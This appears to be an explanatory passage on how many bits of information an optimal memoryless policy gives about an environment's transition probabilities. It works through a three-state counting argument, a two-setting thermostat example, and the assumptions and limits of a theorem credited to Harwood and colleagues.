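With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state. An observer who knows nothing about the environment treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Each of the eight policies is then optimal in exactly one eighth of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal rules out the other seven eighths, which provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the environment.

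The shares are equal because the action labels are arbitrary. Swapping the effects of L and R in the first state turns any environment where LLL is best into one where RLL is best, and the observer considers the two environments equally likely. Two policies can tie for best, but this has probability zero.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the state, has no memory and is exactly optimal. The reward must depend only on the state and must not be the same in every state. The proof covers discounted total reward, average reward over time and, with a minor condition, total reward over a fixed number of steps. The observer's prior doesn't have to be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. Harwood and colleagues leave random or only nearly optimal policies to future work.

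Suppose a thermostat has two unlabelled settings, A and B, and the room is either cold or warm. The reward is 1 when the room is warm and 0 when it is cold, and the optimal policy is to choose A when the room is cold and B when it is warm. Then A is more likely than B to warm a cold room, and B is more likely than A to keep a warm room warm. These two facts are the 2 bits that the formula gives, and they don't include any of the four transition probabilities.

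An optimal policy for one goal contains far less information than a full model of the world. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 independent transition probabilities, but a deterministic policy without memory can carry at most 200 bits about them, because there are only 4^100 such policies. The agents that Richens and colleagues study reveal more because their policies also specify what they would do for many other goals.

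Harwood and colleagues' result would fail if the reward could depend on actions in any way at all. The jammed thermostat is optimal for its matching reward whether its switch controls a heater, a cooler or nothing, so learning that it is optimal for that reward gives 0 bits of information about the environment.
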